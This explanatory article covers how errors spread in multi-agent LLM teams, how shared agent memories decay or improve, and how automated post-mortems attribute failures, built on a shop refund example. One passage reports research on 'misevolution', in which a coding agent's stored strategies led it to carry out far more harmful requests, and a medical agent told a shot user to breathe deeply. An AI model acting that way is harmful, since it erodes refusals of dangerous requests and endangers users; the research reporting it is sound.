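The researchers fitted a statistical model to these results, and it correctly predicted the best kind of team for 87% of configurations not used in the fitting. As a rough guide, adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. One exception was a set of office tasks where single agents scored 62.9%, but teams whose members talked directly to each other did slightly better.

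The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 come from a different measurement. Kim and colleagues call them trace-level factors and estimate them from the tokens in the agents' execution records. They are meant to capture how much extra work failures of coordination cause. For wrong answers the researchers define a separate, task-level factor:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{share of tasks the team fails}}{\text{share of tasks a single agent fails}}.$$

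They give typical values of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this factor. A team whose execution records show errors amplified "17 times" might therefore fail only 10% to 30% more tasks than a single agent.

Wrong answers on these benchmarks could not have reached a ratio of 17.2. A team can't fail more than 100% of its tasks, so that ratio would require the single agent to fail less than 6% of them. On the four benchmarks in the table, single agents failed between 37% and 68%. The task-level factors here are calculated from the study's average scores, and a value below 1 means the team made fewer errors than a single agent.

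| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Web research | 31.8% | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| *Trace-level factor, for comparison* | – | *17.2* | *4.4* |

Central coordination did better than independent agents on both measures, but its advantage was much smaller for wrong answers. On finance questions, even the independent team got fewer wrong than a single agent.

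The factor of 17.2 also can't measure how errors spread from agent to agent, because the independent agents never read one another's work. A final step joined their outputs without comparing them, so one agent's mistake could reach the result but could not mislead another agent. The figure isn't evidence against all forms of independence, either. Agents whose answers go to a vote are just as independent, and Kim and colleagues deliberately left voting out to see what parallel work achieves by itself.

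### Predicting the spread from each agent's behaviour

The shop couldn't work out from any of these averages how errors travel through its own team. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, REPA, for predicting this by measuring the agents one at a time.

The researchers run the same question twice, once normally and once with an error introduced at a chosen point. A separate language model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source, and irrelevance. From many such pairs, the researchers estimate how changes in the messages an agent reads alter its overall input, and how changes in that input alter its output.

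To predict how an error affects the whole team, REPA multiplies these effects along each path the error could take, then adds the products. Suppose the second agent passes on half of any error it receives, and the third passes on 80%. An error that travels through both arrives at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ of its original size. If the third agent also reads the first agent directly, and this route contributes another 0.3, the total is 0.7, so the direct route restores much of what the two agents removed.

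In general, if the matrix $W$ holds the effect of every link and the longest path has $L$ links, the combined effect is

$$I + W + W^2 + \dots + W^L.$$

The term $W^k$ covers all paths with $k$ links. When agents talk back and forth for a few rounds, REPA treats each turn as a separate step, so the sum always ends. The sum also avoids the problem that the spectral radius had with the chain. A one-way chain still has a radius of 0, but the sum includes the first agent's effect on every later agent.

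Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six kinds of team built with three of Alibaba's Qwen models. They used rank correlation to compare its predictions with the measured change in the final output. Rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. REPA averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that related the introduced error to the final output without accounting for the agents in between. Knowing how each agent responds evidently helps to predict which set-ups will let errors through.

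It helps much less with predicting the size of the effect. REPA's predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. In a wider test on ten subjects, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. An operator could use such predictions to decide which of two designs to worry about, but probably not to estimate how many wrong refunds either would produce.

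REPA also depends on the language model that scores the changes. When the researchers compared that model's scores with those of two stronger models, agreement was good for factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect) but only moderate for hallucinations (0.60). They acknowledge that this check doesn't validate the scores behind the main predictions, which came from an earlier scoring procedure. An output can also change a great deal and still be correct, so a large predicted change doesn't necessarily mean a wrong final answer.

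The method may still be useful for deciding where to put a correction. In one experiment, giving retrieved documents to a single agent selected by REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. Giving documents to every agent used far more tokens. Compared with giving them only to the selected agent, it was 2 points more accurate with one model, 4 points less accurate with another, and clearly better with the third. Giving fresh evidence to one well-chosen agent can apparently undo a good part of the damage, which fits the idea that errors shrink where an agent has something to check them against.

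Yu and colleagues also compared an error given to only one agent with an error in the input shared by all the agents. On questions that required facts from several documents, an error at one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same kind of error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. In one mesh, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%. The other agents can overrule an error at one agent because they still have the right fact, which none of them has when the shared input is wrong.

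## Does a shared memory get better or worse with use?

All the agents draw on a shared memory, and their work keeps changing it. In the refund story, each wrongly granted refund went back into the memory as a success and made the next one more likely. Good decisions reinforce themselves in the same way, so whether the memory gets better or worse depends on which kind of entry becomes more common.

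### How closely agents follow what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, followed this loop over long runs of three agents, mostly built on GPT-4o-mini. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks on a network from its traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 past cases and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 new tasks. For every task, the agent retrieved one to four cases with similar inputs and used them as examples.

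The researchers compared four rules for what to store. The strictest rule stored a result only if it matched the known correct answer or, in the driving task, came close enough to it. This rule stood in for a careful human reviewer.

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
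| Results a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only correct results | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates over the whole run. On two of the three tasks, agents that stored everything did worse than agents that learned nothing new, and on the third they did about the same. With the strict rule, performance kept rising as the memory grew.

The third row, on health records, is harder to explain. The language model approved about 1,780 new entries, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the new entries must have been wrong. Yet accuracy was nearly twice what it was with the fixed memory. Approval here meant only that the agent had signaled that it had finished the task. Perhaps that was enough to keep out broken runs, and the next agent can still learn how to search the records from a finished program with a wrong answer.

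Xiong and colleagues call the underlying behaviour experience-following: the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. For the health-record agent, they measured the similarity between outputs with software that detects copied code. They show the relationship mainly in plots of running averages and give no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to tell how strong the relationship is for individual tasks.

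In a second test, the driving agent retrieved the same cases as before, but the researchers replaced its own recorded paths with correct ones. It immediately did better. When the agent stored everything, or whatever a language model approved, the gap between its results with the correct paths and with its own widened over the run, as one would expect if stored errors were causing new ones. With the strict rule, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own records than with the correct paths.

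### A model of the loop

A simple model shows how far such a loop could go. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Suppose agents err 10% of the time when they work unaided, and copy a wrong entry 80% of the time when they retrieve one. If a share $w$ of the memory is wrong, an agent copies an error with probability $0.8w$ and otherwise errs at its usual rate. The probability that its output is wrong is

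$$q(w) = 0.8w + 0.1(1-0.8w) = 0.1 + 0.72w.$$

If the system stores every output and each one replaces a randomly chosen old entry, the memory's error rate settles where new outputs are wrong as often as stored entries, which means $q(w)=w$. The solution is $w = 0.1/0.28 \approx 36\%$, so the agents are wrong about 36% of the time, up from 10% on their own.

Now add a filter that stops 70% of wrong entries and no right ones. The share of wrong entries among those that get through is

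$$w = \frac{0.3\,q(w)}{0.3\,q(w) + 1 - q(w)},$$

which gives $w \approx 4\%$. The filter misses three errors in ten but reduces the wrong share of the memory to about an eighth, because each entry it stops would also have produced copies.

Without a filter, the memory gets worse slowly. If it starts clean, about 9% of its entries are wrong once the agents have written as many new entries as it holds, and 27% are wrong after five times as many. A company that tried out the system for a week could easily miss most of the damage.

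The model assumes that each agent retrieves one entry at random, its unaided error rate never changes, and nobody corrects stored entries. It also assumes that the filter catches every kind of error equally well. If a filter can't recognise one kind, errors of that kind will build up much as they would without it.

The model's least realistic assumption is that correct entries don't help. Under that assumption, agents err 13% of the time even with the filter, compared with 10% without a memory. If retrieving a correct entry instead halves an agent's error rate to 5%, agents err about 22% of the time without the filter and 7% with it. The same memory can therefore make agents worse or better, depending on which entries the system lets in.

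### Deleting entries

Xiong and colleagues also tested ways of removing stored entries. One rule deleted entries that agents had rarely or never retrieved over the last few hundred tasks. Combined with strict storage, it cut the health-record memory from 1,012 entries to 302 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

Another rule deleted an entry if agents had retrieved it at least five times and the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. With strict storage, this raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records, from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks, and by less than one percentage point on driving. All the new entries had passed the strict test for correctness, so most of the deleted ones were probably correct but made poor examples. Their inputs looked similar to later tasks that needed a different answer.

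This kind of deletion needs an accurate judge. When a language model judged the results, the same rule lowered success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1% and on driving from 37.0% to 34.0%. A judge that mislabels results removes useful entries and lets in wrong ones.

### Rewriting that strips out detail

The agents in those experiments stored each case as it happened. Many systems instead have a language model condense cases into lessons and revise the lessons as new cases arrive. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe one way this can fail, which they call context collapse. In their example from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, a model rewrote the whole memory at every step. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below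 the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

The ACE system keeps lessons as separate items and records how often agents found each one helpful or harmful. A language model proposes additions and ordinary software merges them, so no single step can wipe out the rest of the memory.

A memory can also decay more gradually. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could already solve without a memory, and had it update a set of written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only ten of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles in a single pass, it still solved every one, even after 50 rounds of refreshing them. Both methods used the same experiences, so the repeated updates caused the damage.

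To find out which part of the updating was responsible, the researchers restricted what the model could see or do as it wrote.

| How the memory changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model could rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| It could only add lessons | 50.0% |
| It could add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| It could only add lessons, and couldn't see earlier ones | 70.0% |
| The system kept the raw records and no lessons | 76.6% |

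Forbidding rewrites gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons as well gained another 20. These figures don't clearly support the claim by Zhang, Lin and colleagues that rewriting is the most damaging step. A model that reads a flawed lesson before writing the next one seems to repeat the flaw, much as agents copy a flawed case.

The lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied. In a simulated household, for example, lessons about moving objects misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. Monday's refund note lacked such conditions from the start.

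Stronger models delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Four recent models managed their own memories over 400 steps and could revise or delete anything in them. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and ended at 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 also fell from its peak but ended at 48%, above the 40% it scored without memory. The peaks probably overstate the benefit of memory somewhat, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.

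Keeping raw records avoids this kind of decay, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that raw records usually matched or beat the lessons drawn from them. But the records keep growing, and Agent KB's raw records barely helped. *More Memory, Worse Agents* describes a compromise in which the system stores past runs and their outcomes, writes fresh guidance for each task and then discards the guidance. Bad guidance can still affect the memory, because the system stores the run that the guidance shaped.

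Some updates help. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) tested a conversational memory that adjusts the links between its entries after every retrieval. These adjustments raised its score on one benchmark by 2.1 points overall and by 4.2 points on questions about changed facts. Strengthening a link between two facts is presumably less risky than rewriting either of them.

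### Lessons that go out of date

A lesson can become false even if no one edits it. Wednesday's advice to pay late refunds manually was correct when the agent wrote it. If the payment company later fixes the fault, the advice is obsolete, but manual payments still go through. Every use therefore looks like a success, and a rule that deletes entries with bad results would never remove it.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 scenarios in which new evidence makes an earlier memory invalid to test whether models notice the change, reject questions that assume the old state, and act on the new one. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when a user's question contained it. They also struggled to see that one change could invalidate related memories. For example, an agent told that the shop has switched couriers might update the courier's name but keep quoting the old delivery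 times.

Xiong and colleagues sorted tasks into three groups and presented one group after another, so that the typical task changed abruptly. Memories with strict storage and deletion performed well. But the old answers were still correct, so the experiment shows that a memory can adapt to new kinds of work, which is easier than detecting that a stored fact is no longer true.

### Luck recorded as method

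A memory that stores only successes can still include methods that succeeded by chance. Suppose a useless trick is followed by success 20% of the time. If ten agents each try it once, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$. A larger pool of agents produces more data that could expose the trick, but also gives the trick more chances to be stored. If the system doesn't count failures, it gets the extra chances for error without the benefit of the extra data.

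*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot that learned to put a pen in a holder. In four of its seven successful training runs, the success signal arrived while the robot was making a late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be in place. The lesson stored in its memory was to make this adjustment, with a caveat that it might not have caused the success. The robot then succeeded in only five of 20 tests. The tests don't show how it would have done without the lesson, so the lesson may have been useless rather than harmful.

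On another task, tightening a nut, the robot mostly reused stored coordinates in all 20 attempts, of which 14 succeeded and six failed. A memory that kept only the successes would make this method look far more reliable than it was.

Ratings from users make the problem worse, because people often judge a result before its consequences are clear. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a user tells a medical assistant that caffeine relieved a headache, and the assistant stores this as a remedy. The refund habit that Shao and colleagues observed also began with a single high rating.

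An agent may act on an accidental detail in its memory even when it can work out the right answer. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory linked a doubling step in an arithmetic problem to the word "Tuesday". Given a new problem, the agent recognised that the correct answer was 61, doubled it anyway and answered 122.

### Lessons applied in the wrong place

Agents usually retrieve lessons by similarity, and tasks with opposite goals can look very similar. *STRATA* (2026) reports a case from ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. An agent called Hermes had to find a living thing. It retrieved a detailed procedure for a task with the opposite goal, followed it exactly, and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. An agent without a memory solved the task.

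The remedy was to link lessons with opposite goals, so that retrieving one also brought up a warning about the other. With links added by a simple rule, the average ScienceWorld score rose from 78.7 to 96.7. This method depends on someone knowing which goals are opposites. *STRATA* also found that more abstract lessons were safer but helped less, since an agent can't execute them directly.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found related problems in coding agents that used memories from other kinds of programming. Some followed a past case that looked similar only on the surface and ignored the requirements of the current task. Others reused an old method of checking their work and became confident in code that missed part of the specification.

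A lesson can be correct and still not help on new tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) tested agents that learned from failed runs, keeping only lessons that people had verified. The agents did somewhat better on the tasks the lessons came from. In four of five set-ups, however, they did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons, because the lessons were tied to particular steps and conditions of the original tasks. A supervisor who approves shared lessons would therefore need to check where each one applies as well as whether it is correct.

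Safety can suffer in the same way. Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for harm that arises from an agent's own learning, without an attacker. Their coding agent drew its strategies from ordinary software repairs, where doing what the user asks is nearly always right. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused fewer harmful requests and successfully carried out 20.6% of them, up from 0.6%. Telling it to treat the memories only as references reduced this to 13.1%. The researchers compared the strategies with no memory, so it's unclear whether the strategies' content caused the change or whether any long text about getting code to work would have had a similar effect.

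In another of their tests, a medical agent whose past reassurance had been well received told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. That advice might have been good for an anxious patient.

### Memories that kept improving

*MemGuard* (2026) also reports memories that improved with use, like the strict ones in Xiong and colleagues' study. It tested memories that grew over a long series of tasks and were never reset. ReasoningBank gradually overtook an agent without memory, and MemGuard, which stores a verifier's signals with each record, pulled further ahead, especially on two sets of web tasks. However, the scores are cumulative averages, so a late decline would be slow to show.

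*Leto* (2026) measured progress along chains of tasks that depend on one another. Over six purchases, the advantage of using its memory rather than none grew from 1.3 to 7.3 percentage points. In a series of search questions, the advantage grew from zero to about 14 points by the eighth question. But the later tasks needed information from the earlier ones, so an agent without memory was bound to fall behind. The results are good evidence that agents should remember the state of a job, but weaker evidence that general lessons become more useful over time.

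Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) studied more general lessons in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* Their system at IBM collects short lessons from an agent's past runs, merges them into guidelines, and records how many lessons each guideline combines. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept improving as they added guidelines, and it completed 9.5 percentage points more AppWorld tasks with all 191. They conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model. Their system also resembles the single-pass method that held up on the 19 puzzles, because it collects the lessons first and merges them afterwards.

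Most of the successful systems had some evidence that what they stored was correct. The strict memories had correct answers to compare with, and *Learning from Others, Acting for You* stored only fully successful work when its agents learned on the job. ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.5% without correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code ran. When labelling financial documents, it had no such signal, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. But accuracy on another financial task rose by 11 points under the same conditions, so weak feedback doesn't always ruin a memory. ReasoningBank also relies on a fallible language model to judge success.

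Several also had a way to forget. *Let Them Sleep* (Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that periodically groups recent failures, turns each group into a short rule and deletes the original records. Rules then fade unless later experience reinforces them. Performance rose by 7.6 to 11.9 points in three very different settings, with about 30% less stored memory. This seems to contradict the advice to keep raw records. It may have worked because bad rules faded without reinforcement, whereas a lesson in an ordinary memory stays until something removes it.

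For the shop, how the system measures success matters more than the exact rule for deleting notes. Ten agents share the memory, so they could use Monday's note five times within hours, enough to trigger a review of its results under Xiong and colleagues' rule. The note would easily pass if the system scored those results by customer ratings, but if it checked whether the refunds followed the shop's policy, it could delete the note by Tuesday afternoon, after a handful of wrong refunds.

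## Can a post-mortem find the real cause?

The shop's memory could delete Monday's note for its bad results without anyone knowing why they were bad. Preventing another such note takes a post-mortem. Engineers who run large computer services commonly hold one after a serious outage, and many follow a practice called blameless review, which John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued for in a 2012 essay. People who expect punishment leave out details, so the reviewers promise not to punish anyone and assume that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew at the time. They then look for whatever made the mistake easy to make and hard to notice.

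The refund losses had several causes of that kind, including a memory that accepted Monday's note unchecked and ratings that made late refunds look like successes. Agents don't fear losing their jobs, but reviewers who stop once they find a culprit still miss the other causes.

A post-mortem should also end with a change that somebody can test, rather than advice like "Be more careful with refunds." For example, if the shop changes the memory to reject any refund lesson that doesn't cite the policy, it can submit Monday's note again and see whether the memory rejects it.

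Most research on automated post-mortems addresses the narrower question of which agent was responsible for a failure and at which step. Automating this is appealing mainly because it would save labour. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts label 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

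### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

$$t_{\text{fix}} = \min\{t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ reverses the failure}\}.$$

The steps before $t$ stay as they were, and the later ones change to fit the correction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return:

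$$t_{\text{lost}} = \min\{t : \text{every continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}.$$

They add that if a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run remains recoverable until that agent misses it.

Suppose a team of agents handles a refund request for an order that is 41 days old. At step 2, one agent misreads the age as 14 days. At step 3, another concludes that the 30-day policy allows a refund, and at step 4 a third prepares the payment. The only agent that checks the work approves the payment at step 5, and the customer gets the refund.

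Correcting the age at step 2 or refusing at step 5 would have prevented the refund. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition picks step 2, because it takes the earliest step at which a change would have prevented the failure. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the answer is step 5, when the failure became certain. Until then, the run could still have ended well, because the checker might have noticed the error.

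The two answers lead to different lessons. Blaming step 2 suggests "copy the order's age from the database", which prevents this particular misreading. Blaming step 5 suggests "open the order record before approving a refund", which would also catch a wrong price or a wrong customer but adds a look-up to every refund. The shop may well want both lessons, but a system that stores one lesson per failure will keep only the one its definition of the cause selects.

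The point of no return can't come before the earliest correctable mistake. The run could still have succeeded just before the point of no return but not just after it, so a different action at that step could have saved the run. That makes the step a correctable mistake too, and the other definition gives the earliest of these. Without a checker, both definitions would give step 2. They tend to give different steps in teams with more checks, which are the teams where the most effort has gone into reliability.

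Neither definition is easy to apply as written. If all the later steps may change to fit a correction, correcting almost any early mistake could lead to success, so the experts had to judge which mistakes were serious. The other definition requires that every continuation fails, but agents behave partly at random, so there is nearly always some lucky continuation that succeeds. In practice, that requirement has to mean that recovery was no longer realistic.

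### What a model finds when it reads the log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could reproduce the experts' labels, using three ways of reading a log. In the first, the model read the whole log at once and named an agent and a step. In the second, it read step by step and stopped at the first one it judged mistaken. In the third, it chose the half of the log that it judged to contain the mistake, then repeated this with the chosen half until one step remained.

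| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These averages give equal weight to short logs from automatically assembled teams and longer logs from a hand-designed team, and to tests with and without the correct answer to the task. The two best figures, 53.5% and 14.2%, come from different methods, though they often appear together. Reading the whole log seems to make it easier to compare agents but harder to pinpoint a step.

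None of the methods was much better than chance at finding the step that caused the failure. On the short logs, all three did worse than a random guess when the model didn't have the correct answer. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, they almost never found the right step. If a miss of up to five steps counted as correct, whole-log reading succeeded on 43.1% of the hand-designed team's logs, which might be enough to help a person decide where to start reading.

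The logs were part of the problem, along with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They recorded what each agent wrote but left out much of what it had read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from such a log. They built a new benchmark from 220 failed runs of two agent teams and a single coding agent, recording the instructions, inputs and tool results at every step.

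With these full records, GPT-4o read the whole log and named the right agent in 62% of cases and the right step in 28%. When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to 51% and 16%, close to the 2025 figures. Much of the improvement therefore came from the fuller records.

A version that could open individual steps as needed identified the responsible agent 65.9% of the time and the faulty step 30.3% of the time. When it could also edit a suspected step and rerun the system from there, those figures rose to 66.7% and 33.3%. Both versions were given the correct answer; without it, the rerunning version found the step 27.6% of the time. The reruns covered only the next three steps, so they showed whether the agents' behaviour improved locally but not whether the task would have succeeded.

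Early mistakes were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, a team directed by one orchestrating agent, the researchers' method found the mistaken step in 8% of cases when it came in the first third of the run, and in 52% when it came in the last third. A bad plan may not look bad until several later steps have failed. Most of this system's failures began early.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, reanalysed the 2025 logs with a more elaborate method. A model lists the visible errors, draws a graph of which steps depended on which, and makes a first guess at the decisive mistake. Then, for each neighbouring step in the graph, a model corrects everything up to that step and predicts how the run would have ended.

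Averaged over six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, DCFA found the right step in 44.8% of the short logs (about nine steps on average) and 20.7% of the long ones (about 52). The best earlier method reached 32.3% and 16.7% with the same models. Newer models may do better, but DCFA also had the correct answer to each task, which someone reviewing a failure in real use may not have.

DCFA doesn't rerun anything either. The corrected log keeps the later messages as the agents first wrote them, although the agents would have responded differently to the corrected message. In the refund example, the log would still contain the checker's approval of a 14-day-old order after the model had changed the age to 41 days.

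### Is there one right answer?

If every diagnosis became a lesson, about four in five lessons from long logs would start from the wrong step, even with DCFA. This estimate depends on how accurate the labels are.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the low scores come from benchmarks that allow only one right answer, not from weakness in the models. It recommends collecting several diagnoses from repeated runs and different models. Disagreement among experts gives this some support. Before discussing their labels, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect. In the refund example, a model that names step 2 when the label is step 5 scores nothing, even though its finding is useful. However, accepting more answers also makes a benchmark easier to pass by guessing.

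A high accuracy score can also be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined failures on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on airline and retail tasks. On two sets of failures, always naming the last step as the cause matched the labels 88% and 96% of the time. An attribution tool with 90% accuracy on such a set may therefore have learned nothing about what causes failures.

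### Learning from many failures at once

A method that is often wrong about single failures can still be informative about many of them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues counted how often each method attributed a failure to each agent in the hand-designed team. All three methods picked out the web-browsing agent most often, as did the human experts. A developer could reasonably have started with that agent without trusting any one diagnosis, provided the methods weren't all biased against it.

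Another option is to compare failures with successes. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes FAMAS, which ranks agents by how differently they appear in successful and failed runs. This takes little computation and needs no labels, but it can wrongly implicate an agent that is used mostly in hard cases. If the shop calls in a disputes agent only for angry customers, that agent will appear in many failures it did not cause.

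MAST, a taxonomy that Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues published in 2025, sorts failures into fourteen types. These fall into three groups: faults in how developers specified the system, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of results. In the refund example, the approval at step 5 would probably count as poor checking.

The shop can learn little from one such record, but forty in a month would be a reason to examine how its checker works. The shop could also count again after changing the checker. But a failure type is closer to a symptom than to a cause. The most common type in the MAST study, repeating a step already taken, could result from lost context or from a tool that doesn't signal when it has finished, and these would need different repairs.

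### Failures that began in an earlier run

All these methods pick the cause from the steps or agents of the failed run, but Monday's note comes from a different run. On Tuesday, an agent reads a request, retrieves the note and grants the refund. If the log shows only what the agent wrote, the refund looks like a misreading of the policy, and a reviewer will probably blame the model.

Reviewers have mistakenly blamed the model for failures that came from a document in shared memory. The shop might then retrain or replace its model while leaving the document in place, and the new model could follow it too.

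Recording retrieved entries as part of each agent's input would at least let the reviewer see the note. A more direct test is to run Tuesday's request again without the note. If the agent now refuses the refund, the note made the difference, and its provenance leads back to Monday. If the agent still grants the refund, cleaning up the memory won't help.

### Changing one step and running again

The same kind of test works for a single step. *DoVer* (2025) tests a diagnosis by editing the suspected step and checking whether the failure goes away. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a model propose several small corrections to a step and reruns everything after that step.

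One successful rerun after changing a step proves little, because the agents might have succeeded the second time anyway. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore measures how changing a step shifts the distribution of outcomes. It also handles failures with more than one cause. Suppose a refund has both the wrong amount and the wrong account number. If only one is corrected, the refund still fails, so a test that changes one step at a time would miss both mistakes. The method instead uses Shapley values, which average a step's effect over every possible order of corrections. Here, each correction fixes the refund only when it comes second, so each mistake gets half the responsibility. The researchers tested the method on artificial cases with known causes.

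The most careful test of this kind comes from Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, who compare every repair with a placebo. They simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. A diagnosing model reads the log of a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the exact state before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent finish the job five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The score is

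$$\text{repair} = \text{success rate with the new action} - \text{success rate with the original action}.$$

In one run, an agent calculated and paid a customer's compensation for late deliveries, but the simulation rejected its email to the customer. Nine of the thirteen diagnosing models rewrote the email. The agent then succeeded in four or five out of five attempts, compared with one out of five with its original email. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five attempts, compared with three successes out of five with the original refund. Comparing the model's answer with a label would not have shown that its misdiagnosis made the agent's results worse.

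Across 62 failed runs, repair scores ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for xAI's Grok 4.7, but no difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. As a placebo, the software repeated the agent's own action at a random step, and the agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, the diagnosing models would have received credit for many of these recoveries.

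Agreement with other models did not reliably predict success at repair. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of cases, but came eighth on repair. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.43 across all thirteen models. The models' repair scores were close, so some of the mismatch may be chance. Blaming the last step didn't work here either. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last one.

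These results are much more encouraging than the accuracy figures, but they concern single agents, and Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred when the agent tried again. They also looked for such failures in a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, and found three in 210 attempts. When they replayed those three runs, the agent still succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. Many failures of a capable agent may therefore be bad luck, with no single step that reliably causes them. A post-mortem on one of them would still produce a cause and a lesson, so it seems sensible to rerun the unchanged task a few times before starting the review.

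Replay also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. The simulated shop can do this, and its software checks that every earlier observation comes out identical before changing anything. A real shop can't take back a payment to see what the customer would have done, and a courier's website may give a different answer a few days later. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines which reconstructed runs are faithful enough to analyse, and treats this separately from whether the diagnosis is right.

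### Do later runs go better?

A company holds a post-mortem to improve its next runs, but a repair that rescues the failed run may not help later ones. It may not even suit the agent that has to carry it out. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) prepared several possible repairs for each of 60 failed runs by a small Qwen model on simulated household tasks. They chose a repair by having either the small model or one twice its size finish the task five times with each. Repairs chosen using the larger model raised the small model's chance of success by 25 percentage points less than those chosen using the small model itself. That gap is about a third of the gain from choosing well rather than at random. Twenty trials per repair with the larger model were no more useful for choosing than two with the small one.

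The larger model may recover from a mistake without help, so testing repairs on it doesn't show which ones the weaker model needs. Choosing repairs from the log alone, without any trials, was even worse. On 30 household failures for which some repair was known to help, the agent lost 53 points when a judging model chose this way, partly because the log didn't show what was inside closed containers. If the shop uses a powerful model to review its cheaper refund agents, it should test the recommended change on the refund agents themselves. The loss from testing on a mismatched model was much smaller in some other settings, such as 3 points on a set of customer-service tasks where the choice of repair mattered little.

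A model that explains failures well isn't necessarily good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis had four of their diagnosing models watch the same failed runs unfold, without knowing how they would end. Each could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible, such as paying a refund. Three did about as well as they had in hindsight, but GPT-6.1 Sol dropped from 45.2 points to 30.6. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make its original mistake.

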